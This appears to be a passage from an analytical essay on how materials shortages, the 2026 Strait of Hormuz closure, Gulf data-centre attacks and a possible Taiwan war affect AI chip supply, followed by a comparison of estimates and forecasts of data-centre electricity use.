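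Helium carries heat away from the wafer during many of these operations. Rare earths are used in the magnets of precision motors and in the coatings that protect the inside of etching machines. After fabrication, a packaging plant mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a shared base, and a server maker builds the package into racks for a data centre. According to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), TSMC handles nearly all leading-edge fabrication and packaging, and two of the three main memory makers are South Korean.

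| Step | Main source | Approximate share | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | Two companies at Spruce Pine | 70–90% (estimates vary) | Stocks, synthetic quartz, smaller deposits |
| Helium | Qatar | 30% or more before the 2026 war | American and Algerian gas, recycling |
| Refined rare earths for magnets | China | 90% | Stocks, a few refineries elsewhere |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | Nothing, though installed machines keep running |
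| Leading-edge fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Nearly all AI chips | Samsung and Intel, after a redesign |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all | One another, in part |

The materials at the top of the table have more substitutes than the machines and factories below them. Most of the recent shocks have hit the materials.

### Quartz mines and mineral controls

Hurricane Helene dropped about two feet of rain on Spruce Pine in late September 2024. Both quartz producers, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, stopped work on 26 September, and the storm cut off power, roads and the railway. For a short time the world lost most of its supply of the quartz that every wafer maker needs. Sibelco was producing and shipping again about two weeks later, and chip output did not visibly fall because companies further along the supply chain had enough stock to outlast the interruption. If the flood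 had wrecked the processing plants and kept them shut for a year, those stocks would have run out.

The Chinese export controls of 2025 disrupted supply without physical damage. In April, China responded to American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Its magnet exports in May were 74% lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift model in Japan. By August, China's magnet exports were higher than a year earlier.

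The interruption in magnet deliveries caused chip makers less trouble than carmakers. TSMC's revenue grew by more than 30% in 2025. A car factory uses magnets in every vehicle it builds, while a chip factory needs them mainly when it buys or repairs a machine, so a few months without deliveries affect it less. The shortage of yttrium, which protects etching chambers from plasma, came closer to disrupting chip making, and prices outside China rose many times over by the end of the year.

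In October China announced much wider rules, under which it would review exports for advanced chips case by case. It suspended the rules the next month after talks with the United States. Carmakers would have paid more for magnets in May, but they needed a licence and could not buy one. A government can also lift such a restriction within days, so its effects are less lasting than the loss of a mine and harder to predict.

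### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The 2026 war is a much longer test. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, to ships it called hostile. hormuz.now's *Is the Strait of Hormuz Open?* (2026), a tracking site, lists 57 crossings on the first day of the war and four on 2 March. In normal times, about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium passed through the strait. Iranian strikes in March damaged Ras Laffan, the Qatari gas complex that produces the helium.

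In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that allowed safe passage for 60 days. World Oil's *Hormuz reopening gains momentum as tankers resume transit* (2026) reported that Qatari cargoes were among those moving again. But the truce failed, and the United States reimposed its naval blockade of Iran in July. Attacks on shipping kept rising. Stockwell and Elsebai reported for CNN, in *Iranian attacks in the Strait of Hormuz at the highest*, that attacks in October exceeded 30 in a month for the first time in the war.

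How closed the strait is in December depends on which ships one counts:

- Ships with their tracking devices switched on average about seven crossings a day, or 8% of normal, according to IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Status Today*.
- Many others cross "dark", with their trackers off and often with an American escort. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) gives about 32 US-assisted crossings a day in late November, against 138 vessels of all kinds a day in 2025.
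- The British navy's shipping monitor puts total traffic about 65% below its pre-war level, a figure in IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Latest* (2026).

Between a quarter and a third of the old traffic is therefore probably getting through, at great cost and risk. Chip makers have had no dependable route out of the Gulf for nine months, far longer than the quartz mines were shut.

Helium caused the most alarm. The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, found in *AI & Data Centers* (2026) that South Korea had taken 55% of its helium from the Gulf and Taiwan 69%. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Qatar supplied nearly 88% of Taiwan's imports of rare gases as a group in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Buyers had moved towards a single supplier while the market was calm, presumably to save money.

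Stocks could not cover a gap of this length. South Korea reportedly had enough helium to last until June, according to Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry*. Helium is also hard to stockpile. Its atoms leak through seals, and a transport tank can keep it liquid for only about 45 days before it boils off, according to *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. Some American suppliers can draw on larger reserves in underground salt caverns.

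Access to other suppliers made the difference. By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were getting more of their helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reports that American helium exports have risen 70% since the war began and that spot prices have tripled. The new supplies arrived even though Russia restricted its own exports from April and China imposed a temporary ban. Luck helped too, because the helium market had been in surplus in 2025, as Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* notes.

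The helium shortage continues, but in November Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. One of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a smaller chip maker in Minnesota, has restricted its allocations.

Experts disagree about how quickly the helium shortage could end. The consultant Phil Kornbluth said in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) that it would probably end at once if the strait reopened. But Qatar expects repairs to the whole Ras Laffan complex to take at least three years, and it has not disclosed the state of the helium plants there. If those plants are badly damaged, the shortage will last longer than Kornbluth predicts.

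### Why chip makers can outbid other users

The main reply to the stability argument is that chip makers can outbid almost anyone else for whatever runs short. For example, chip making uses between a fifth and a quarter of the world's helium. If the Gulf's third of the supply disappears completely, chip makers can still buy as much as before, provided that everyone else cuts back by a little over 40%. Hospitals have more to lose than people who fill party balloons, since MRI scanners need liquid helium, but engineers can modify the scanners to recycle it.

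Electricity is a better test of the reply because fabs use so much of it. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's electricity. Epoch AI calculates that this cost about $3 billion at the average industrial price, or roughly 3% of the company's revenue. Taiwan gets more than 30% of its power from gas, and by April the war had raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by around 70%.

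TSMC would remain profitable even if the price of power rose tenfold, which would add costs equal to about 27% of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, its operating income was $27.4 billion on revenue of $46.7 billion (The Tribune, *TSMC October revenue surges 59.7% YoY to USD 17.61 billion*, 2026). That is a margin of 59%, so more than half of the profit would remain.

Nvidia, which sells the chips, can also afford to pay more. If it sells a processor for $40,000 at a gross margin of 75%, its suppliers receive $10,000. If they doubled their prices, Nvidia would still keep half of the sale price. It has used this financial strength to reserve supplies years ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in the spring to $390 billion in October, and that long-term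 memory contracts account for most of the latest increase.

### Epoch AI's forecast and what happened next

On 10 April, during a shaky ceasefire, Epoch AI used this reasoning to forecast what would happen if the strait stayed closed for many more months. It rated the risk of disruption as low for Asian fabs and American data centres, and medium for data centres in Europe and the rest of Asia. In the Gulf, it rated the risk as medium to high for data centres and high for the flow of investment. It expected the war to have little effect on the growth of AI computing unless the fighting escalated dramatically.

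The strait did stay mostly closed, as the forecast had assumed, so the forecast can be checked against what happened. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October, 110% more than a year earlier. The Tribune reports that TSMC's revenue rose 50.9% in the third quarter and 59.7% in October alone. An advanced chip takes about three months to fabricate and several more weeks to package and test, so most of the chips in these figures must have started production after the war began. Without resupply, South Korea's reported helium stocks would also have run out before the quarter started.

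Chip prices have been rising fast, which can raise revenue on its own, so counts of chips are better evidence of output. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI processors, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. The new ones were also more powerful, so the computing capacity it shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Across all makers, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

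The forecast about chips has therefore held up well. It is harder to show that the war had no effect, because nobody can observe how many chips the industry would have made without it. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, though the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%* that Nvidia could meet only about 70% of its customers' demand in August, so there is certainly some shortage. The investment company BlackRock, quoted by Axios, attributes the rise in chip prices to soaring demand and thinks that people overstate the effect of disrupted supply. The memory shortage began before the war, which fits that view.

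Rising costs could have a slower effect. The Asia Group thought fears about helium were overstated in the near term and worried more about many smaller price increases arriving together. Aluminium was 20–30% more expensive than a year before. Refiners need sulphuric acid to produce much of the world's copper, and part of the sulphur for it comes through the strait. Diesel adds to the cost of moving everything to a building site, and higher inflation could raise interest rates for companies that borrow to build. These pressures had not stopped the growth in chip sales by October, but data centres take longer to plan than chips do to make, so a fall in new projects would appear later.

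### Where money stops helping

Outbidding other buyers only redistributes a supply that exists and that someone is free to sell. It worked for helium because two-thirds of the world's supply was still on the market. If a fire destroyed ASML's assembly halls, TSMC could not buy new EUV machines from anyone else at any price. Buyers would bid up the price of second-hand machines, but the number of machines would not increase.

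Governments can also override the market in deciding who gets electricity. In a severe fuel shortage, Taiwan and South Korea might ration it to keep homes supplied. Epoch AI suspects that chip fabs would be the last industrial customers to lose power, and suggests that the United States would supply gas if chip production were in danger. Both guesses seem reasonable, but they depend on political decisions, and a government whose voters face blackouts would consider more than a company's profit margin.

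The rich firms are also vulnerable because they depend on poorer ones. The Asia Group points out that smaller fabs in Malaysia and Vietnam have thinner margins and smaller reserves, and would get less diplomatic help in a real shortage. A server needs power controllers, sensors and other cheap chips as well as processors, so a missing part worth a few dollars can delay a rack worth millions. Polar, the Minnesota firm with restricted helium, makes chips for data-centre servers, among other things. If Nvidia and TSMC outbid a firm like Polar for helium, they may delay their own products. They could prevent this by paying the supplier more or sharing their helium, but only if they know which of their many suppliers is in trouble.

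### The attacks on Gulf data centres

The war has also put data centres at risk. In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, interrupting the company's services. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a gigawatt-scale site under construction for OpenAI. According to *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026), the Gulf states had planned 8–10 GW of AI computing capacity in total, so the attacks matter to anyone who expects the region to relieve pressure on American grids.

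Soliman, of the Middle East Institute in Washington, thinks the plans will survive. He argues that the Gulf has long-term state funding and cheap energy, and is close to users in South Asia and East Africa. He also cites the record of its air defences. By 6 May, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, and about 93% of the missiles and 95% of the drones had failed to hit anything. He concludes that defending AI data centres is quite feasible.

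An interception rate that protects a country tolerably well can still leave a single building in serious danger. If each drone has a 95% chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping all 20 drones aimed at one campus is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves the attacker a 64% chance of hitting it at least once. One hit would not necessarily destroy a large site, and defenders would probably concentrate on protecting a target as valuable as Stargate UAE.

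The Gulf's energy advantage is also disputed. Epoch AI cites Amelia Michael, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, who finds that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States. On this view, companies build in the Gulf partly to win favour with its investors. Epoch AI doubted that the region would ever have hosted more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres, so cancelling every project there would mostly shift construction elsewhere, with some delay because good sites with grid connections are scarce.

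The money may matter more than the buildings. Gulf investments in AI reportedly total $300 billion, and that wealth comes from oil and gas sales. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day went through the strait. In April, Saudi Arabia and the UAE could send only a little over 5 million a day through pipelines that avoid it. Three Gulf states were reviewing how they use their sovereign funds, according to a Reuters report that Transformer cites, although Saudi Arabia and the UAE said their long-term plans had not changed. By May, the large investor Brookfield had confirmed that its $20 billion partnership with Qatar's fund would go ahead.

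Several American companies were keeping quiet and waiting. Officials have obvious reasons to say during a war that nothing will change, so the companies' silence is at least as informative as such assurances. But the industry as a whole could bear even a full withdrawal of Gulf money. Gulf investment in AI is tens of billions of dollars a year, while Epoch AI expects total AI investment worldwide to pass $1 trillion a year soon. The loss would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Google or Microsoft, which can pay for much of their building from their own profits.

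### A war over Taiwan

None of these shocks removed a step that had no substitute. A war over Taiwan would remove one. The island's fabs have never faced anything like that, though they have coped well with natural disasters. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours, but its engineers could do that because the power stayed on and spare parts could arrive.

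A Chinese blockade would deprive Taiwan's chip makers of both stability and energy, even if no fab were hit. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel and keeps only about 11 days' worth of natural gas. In war games run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and described in *Lights Out?* (2025), the island ran out of gas in about ten days and coal in about seven weeks. TSMC's fabs draw nearly 3 GW on average. The company could afford almost any price for gas, but it could not get gas from tankers that were unable to dock.

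Published estimates of the damage differ widely because they measure different things. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of its yearly output, and a blockade about half as much. Those figures include lost trade with China and turmoil in financial markets as well as missing chips. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, covers only the loss of chips. It estimates that a year without Taiwan's contract chip factories would cost electronics makers $490 billion in revenue. The loss would be larger now, because TSMC's sales in the first ten months of 2026 were more than twice those of all of 2021.

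The same report estimated that other countries would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace the lost factories. This fits the three to five years that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for a single new fab, but both figures assume that builders can get the machines and skilled workers they need. After a war, every builder would want ASML's EUV machines at once, and ASML makes only a few dozen a year. Many of the people who can run the most advanced processes would be in Taiwan, dead, or unwilling to help whoever controlled the island.

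Some production would continue from the start. TSMC has been making chips in Arizona since late 2024, and made its first wafers there for Nvidia's Blackwell processors in October 2025, though they still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Samsung and Intel have advanced fabs of their own, but these can't make a chip designed for TSMC's process without a redesign, which usually takes a year or more. China also makes AI chips, in much smaller numbers. The world would still have far fewer new AI chips for several years, even if the fighting didn't reach South Korea's memory factories.

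If the supply of new chips stopped completely, chips already installed would keep working. A processor in a Texas data centre needs electricity, cooling and an occasional spare part, but its daily operation does not depend on Taiwan. If 5% of the installed chips failed each year, 95% would remain after one year and about 86% after three. People could still use AI models, and companies could still train them.

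The loss would be in growth. Epoch AI finds that total computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace would otherwise have continued, then one year after a complete halt the world would have 0.95 ÷ 2.6, or a little over a third, of the computing it would have had. The gap would widen every year until new fabs opened. A total loss of supply is an extreme assumption, so the real shortfall would be smaller, but it would still be far larger than any effect the closure of Hormuz has had.

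How likely such a war is is a matter of judgement. The 2023 paper that put the chance of AGI by 2043 below 1% estimated a 30% chance that wars of any kind would derail the necessary build-up. Soliman draws a more hopeful lesson from Taiwan, where five decades of Chinese threats have not driven investment away and the chip industry has grown stronger. He is right that investors tolerate a threat for a long time, but their tolerance has also let the world's most advanced chip making concentrate in Taiwan, so an attack now would do far more damage than one thirty years ago.

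## How much electricity data centres use now

If chip making stopped, the installed chips would keep running, and they already use a lot of electricity. Nobody meters the world's data centres as a group, and few technology companies publish detailed figures, so every total is estimated from something easier to count, such as chips sold or cooling fans on a roof.

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA, whose figure is the most widely used. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) splits this total into 155 TWh at AI-focused data centres and 330 TWh at all the others, which handle email, video, banking and the rest of the internet.

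S&P Global's estimate for the same year is about 788 TWh, over 60% higher than the IEA's. It includes cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out and which probably uses 150–200 TWh, between half and two-thirds of the gap. Our World in Data attributes the rest to S&P starting from data centres' capacity and assuming how much of it is in use, while the IEA tries to estimate the equipment's consumption more directly. Neither organisation publishes enough detail for an outsider to resolve the difference.

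### Counting servers, chips and cooling fans

The most fully documented estimate is for the United States. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, build it up in four steps:

1. They take shipments of servers and AI chips from market research firms.
2. They assume that a server with AI chips lasts five years, which gives the number installed at any time.
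3. They multiply the number of each type by its average power.
4. They add storage and networks, then multiply by a factor for cooling and electrical losses.

The third step is the hardest, because a server uses much less power when it has no work. The model uses this formula:

**average power = (power when working × utilisation) + (power when idle × (1 − utilisation))**

If a server draws 10 kW when working and 2 kW when idle, it averages 8.4 kW when it trains models and is busy 80% of the time. It averages 3.6 kW if it answers users' questions and is busy 20% of the time. Operators need enough servers for the busiest hour of the day, so many servers are mostly idle at night.

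By this method, American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. In the model, consumption rises by 22% in 2025, to about 234 TWh, a little under half of the IEA's world total.

The 20% utilisation for inference comes from conversations with industry experts, and Smith and colleagues found no measurements to confirm it. Their previous report, in 2024, assumed 40%. Measured idle power is about 20% of a server's rated power, but some people in the industry think idle power could reach 50% where operators keep machines ready to respond instantly.

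Epoch AI instead counts chips and estimates the power they could draw rather than the energy they use. It multiplies the number of each AI chip sold since 2022 by the chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. This gives about 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand of 31 GW. The chips alone account for about 12 GW. The count leaves out small manufacturers and extrapolates some sales for the last quarter, but the bigger simplification is the assumption that every chip runs at full power at the same time.

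Epoch AI uses satellite images to estimate the power capacity of individual sites. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates roughly how much power the computers can use. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in the site's permit implies almost exactly the same figure.

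The method can also fail badly. The analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

The satellite survey covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%), and its sites need 19.6 GW including cooling. If the survey covers the same share of power as of computing, the world total in December 2026 is about 43 GW, with a range of 25 to 65 GW. This is consistent with rapid growth from 30 GW a year earlier, but the range is too wide to determine the growth rate.

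### From 30 GW to a year's consumption

Thirty gigawatts running continuously for a year would use 263 TWh. The IEA's figure for AI-focused data centres in 2025 is 155 TWh, about 59% of that. The two figures differ in more than how heavily the machines are used, so this does not necessarily mean that the machines run at 59% of their capacity.

The 30 GW is a total for the last day of the year, when there were far more chips than in January. Ostrovsky writes that the power AI data centres require has roughly doubled each year. If it doubled steadily during 2025, from 15 to 30 GW, the average over the year was 21.6 GW. Chips also take time to install, and Epoch AI assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and use. Data centres typically draw 60–80% of their power capacity on average.

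| Assumption | Average power | Energy in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 GW runs all year | 30 GW | 263 TWh |
| Capacity doubles during the year | 21.6 GW | 190 TWh |
| Chips also start work three months after sale | 18.2 GW | 159 TWh |
| They also average 60–80% of capacity | 11–15 GW | 96–128 TWh |
| IEA estimate for AI-focused data centres | 17.7 GW | 155 TWh |

After all the corrections, the estimate from the chip count is lower than the IEA's. The utilisation assumptions in Smith and colleagues' model would lower it further, because they imply that AI servers will average less than half their rated power by 2030.

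The most likely explanation for the remaining gap is that the two organisations define AI use differently. Epoch AI counts AI chips and their share of a building's overhead, while the IEA counts the whole of an AI-focused data centre, including ordinary servers and storage. The IEA's own figures for 2024 show how large the difference can be. *Understanding AI Energy Use*, by Koomey and Masanet, cites the agency's estimate that servers with AI chips used about 15% of data-centre electricity that year, or roughly 62 TWh. The figures of 155 TWh and 50% growth imply about 103 TWh for AI-focused sites in the same year. Some of that difference could also come from a revision of the earlier estimate.

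Figures based on grid connections are even further from actual use. According to the IEA, operators often request a larger connection than they need at first and fill the building with servers over time. Smith and colleagues say that operators also want spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance, and put average use at around 50% of connection capacity. A "1 GW data centre" in a newspaper report may therefore use 4.4 TWh a year, half of what it would use if it drew 1 GW constantly.

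### The largest sites

The largest AI data centre in operation is Amazon's New Carlisle site, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) places Colossus 2 in Memphis second, with 946 MW. Four in five of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

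Several companies are building sites that will be larger by 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of that year, New Carlisle 1,925 MW, OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico 1,750 MW and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana 1,632 MW. If cooling adds 20% and the average load is 70%, Fairwater would use about 17 TWh a year, or 3.4% of what the world's data centres used in 2025.

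The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Construction plans imply slower growth, unless a project that Epoch AI does not yet track overtakes Fairwater. The record would rise from 1,037 MW in November 2026 to 2,263 MW in spring 2028, doubling about every 16 months.

### A small share of the world's electricity, in a few places

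The world generated about 31,800 TWh of electricity in 2025, of which data centres used 1.5% and AI-focused ones about 0.5%. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' use grew 17% that year, while world electricity demand grew 3%. Even so, the extra 70 TWh was only about 8% of the increase in world demand. The rest came from many other uses, including air conditioners, factories and electric cars.

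Data centres use about 5% of electricity in the United States and 1.6% in Europe. AI-focused data centres probably use about 2% of US electricity. These averages hide most of the strain, because each data centre draws on a local grid. Data centres use more than 20% of the electricity in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. Five regional clusters hold nearly half of US data centre capacity.

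Jonathan Koomey, who has studied the electricity use of computers since the 1990s, finds that demand is rising in parts of Virginia, Texas, Georgia, California and Ohio, but not in many other states (Koomey, 2026, *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*). Of four large utility areas in Ohio, only one has seen significant growth in recent years.

New AI sites are also near existing demand. Slides the IEA presented in June 2026 show that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres then under construction in the United States were within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. A country can therefore have plenty of electricity in total while one of its utilities struggles to serve a few new customers.

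### Forecasts for 2030

The forecasts cover different things, and some give energy while others give power, which makes them look further apart than they are. Converting each to a yearly growth rate makes them easier to compare. Calculating that rate for two of the forecasts for AI in the United States requires a starting point, so the table uses an assumed US share of between half and three-quarters of Epoch AI's 30 GW.

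| Forecast | Covers | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World, all data centres | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 | 14% |
| IEA | World, AI-focused | 155 TWh in 2025 | 465 TWh in 2030 | 25% |
| Smith and colleagues | US, all data centres | 192 TWh in 2024 | 649 TWh in 2030 (range 521–843) | 23% (18–28%) |
| Electric Power Research Institute | US, all data centres | 21–22 GW average in 2024 | 45–94 GW average in 2030 | 13–28% |
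| Ostrovsky | US, AI capacity | 15–22.5 GW at end of 2025 | 100 GW in 2030 | 35–46% |
| Anthropic | US, AI capacity | 15–22.5 GW at end of 2025 | 50 GW in 2028 | 30–49% |

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body funded largely by utilities, bases its scenarios for data centres' electricity use on a list of building projects. The low scenario, explained in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), assumes that developers finish most of the projects now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The medium scenario assumes that they finish everything under construction, three-quarters of the projects in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning. Data centres would use 9% of American electricity in 2030 in the low scenario, 13% in the medium and 17% in the high.

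The IEA and Berkeley Lab both start from equipment shipments, but their forecasts differ widely. Smith and colleagues forecast that data centres in the United States will use 649 TWh in 2030, while the IEA's 2025 forecast was about 430 TWh, a third less. They describe the two methods as broadly similar and attribute the gap to assumptions about how many chips will ship. If their forecast and the IEA's 950 TWh for the world were both right, the American share would rise from a little under half to 68%.

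The IEA's forecast also allows for bottlenecks in grid connections and equipment, while Smith and colleagues deliberately leave out grid limits and changes in supply chains. Their forecast is therefore closer to the electricity the industry would use if it could install everything the market researchers expect it to buy. In their model, the assumption about how heavily inference servers are used has the largest effect. Raising both utilisation and idle power to 30% adds 133 TWh in 2030, while shortening chip life by a year removes 59 TWh.

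Ostrovsky's 100 GW is the highest figure in the table. Running at 60–80% of capacity, it would use 526–701 TWh a year, more than the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use worldwide. Doubling every year for five more years would take American AI capacity from 15 GW to 480 GW, so a forecast of 100 GW implies continued growth, but at a much slower rate.

### The power for a single training run

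EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, forecasts that the largest training runs will need 1–2 GW each by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, on a cluster that drew 22 MW. For Grok 3, which came out about two years later, xAI used a site with about 150 MW. The forecast rests on a simple relation between yearly growth factors:

**growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)**

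Training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If each year chips do 33% more work per watt and training runs last 10% longer, power grows 2.9-fold a year, or 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10). If efficiency improves by 52% and duration by 20%, power grows 2.3-fold. Power has actually grown about 2.2-fold a year since 2018, and this rate gives the low end of the forecast.

The duration of a training run matters because spreading the same work over more months requires less power at any moment. Runs had been getting 25–50% longer each year, but many now exceed 100 days, and a developer who waits too long will release a model that is already out of date. EPRI therefore expects duration to grow more slowly, which raises its power forecast above the historical trend. If developers slowed the growth of compute instead of using more power, the forecast would be too high. The forecast also leaves out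 limits on power supply, and EPRI says that 10 GW runs may not be feasible by 2030.

Anthropic forecast even faster growth in *Build AI in America* (2025), with single training runs using 2 GW data centres in 2027 and 5 GW ones in 2028. It expected several American companies to each need a 5 GW site, which would take up 20–25 GW of the 50 GW it forecast in total, and inference to need at least as much again. Anthropic was asking the government for faster permits and grid connections in the same paper, so it had an interest in a large figure.

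### Reasons to distrust the forecasts

Planners have overestimated electricity demand before, at great expense. In the 1970s, utilities in Washington State started building five nuclear reactors, but the decade's energy shocks ended the earlier growth trend and the expected demand never came. The utilities completed only one reactor, and some customers in the region still pay for the other four, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026).

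In 1999, many people believed a forecast that the internet would soon need half of America's electricity. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, traces the claim to the coal industry and says that investors built hundreds of unneeded power plants partly because of it. Latitude Media recounts how a Berkeley Lab team that included Koomey showed that the claim was wrong. Koomey (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, estimates that all computing together used about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024.

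The years after 1999 are a better guide than the forecast. Electricity use by data centres roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, which prompted operators to look for savings. From 2010 to 2018 it hardly grew, although people used the internet far more. Koomey and Masanet think something similar could happen with AI, but that nobody yet knows how much efficiency will offset demand. They list four other sources of uncertainty, from the demand for AI services to government policy, and recommend a range of scenarios instead of a single forecast. This is sound advice, but a utility with a range of scenarios still has to decide how many power lines to build.

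Duplicate requests are a more immediate problem. A developer looking for a site may approach several utilities, and each may add the whole project to its forecast. In September 2025, a federal energy commissioner, David Rosner, asked grid operators how they check whether a project is real (Fortune, 2025). Koomey (2026) quotes an estimate that connection queues may be three to five times larger than what developers will build. By February 2025, the Texas grid operator had requests for 99 GW of new demand, including 41 GW from data centres, compared with a record peak demand of 85.5 GW.

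This is a strong objection to utilities' forecasts and to any headline that adds up announced projects. EPRI itself warns that announced capacity shows what is planned and should not be used as a forecast of peak demand. The objection applies much less to the estimates of the IEA, Berkeley Lab and Epoch AI, because a developer can ask five utilities for the same gigawatt but will buy the chips only once. However, buyers order chips only six months to two years ahead, so any chip-based forecast for 2030 relies on guesswork about later sales.

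Amory Lovins, a physicist who has argued for energy efficiency since the 1970s, makes the broadest case against the forecasts. He warns of an "electricity bubble" in which ordinary customers would pay for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of unneeded power plants. In May 2025 he wrote that AI used about 11% of data-centre electricity and that its effect on American demand was barely detectable. The IEA put the share used by AI-focused sites at about a third that year, though part of the difference comes from definitions.

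Lovins's estimate that data centres could plausibly account for about a quarter of the growth in US electricity demand for the rest of the decade has held up better. Smith and colleagues now put the share at 33% for 2024 to 2030. Their figure is also consistent with Koomey's expectation, in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, that factories, electric vehicles and buildings would add much more demand than data centres.

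### How the forecasts of 2024 and 2025 have done

Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, matching the IEA's April 2025 projection. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report projected that data centres would use 6.7–12% of American electricity in 2028, and the new central estimate for that year, 464 TWh, falls in the middle of that range. But the agreement is partly due to errors that cancelled out. Market researchers have since cut their forecasts of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half, while raising their revenue forecasts, because companies are buying fewer chips that are each more powerful and more expensive.

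EPRI's May 2024 forecast that data centres would use 4.6–9.1% of American electricity by 2030 (S&P Global, 2024) was too low. They already use about 5%, and the new forecast range in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) starts at the top of the old one.

Several forecasts of AI capacity were also too low. Anthropic cites a 2023 forecast by Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, that AI data centres would need 14–19 GW worldwide by 2028, but the chips sold by the end of 2025 could already draw far more. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives about 21 GW for 2025, while Epoch AI's figure for the end of that year is 30 GW. The ITU report also repeats a projection by the think tank RAND of 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030. At recent growth rates the world could reach 68 GW during 2027. To reach 327 GW, capacity would have to grow by about 61% a year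 until the end of the decade.

In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI assumed that the world had 10 GW of AI capacity, half of it in the United States, and that US capacity would pass 50 GW by 2030. Their starting point was too low, so reaching 50 GW now requires growth of 17–27% a year instead of 58%. One of their slower scenarios used Bloomberg Intelligence's projection that the largest companies' spending on AI would rise to $525 billion by 2032. The IEA expects five technology companies to invest about $700 billion in 2026 alone, most of it in data centres.

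The same correction makes Anthropic's 50 GW by 2028 look less extreme than it did in 2025. Starting from 5 GW, American capacity would have had to more than double every year to reach that figure, but starting from 15 GW or more, it needs to grow by half or less each year. Anthropic's forecast for single sites looks too high. Epoch AI expects the largest site in 2028, Fairwater, to have about 2.7 GW including cooling, a little over half of the 5 GW that Anthropic expected one training run to use. A company could still reach 5 GW by linking several sites, as Google has done on a smaller scale with clusters 15 to 50 miles apart.

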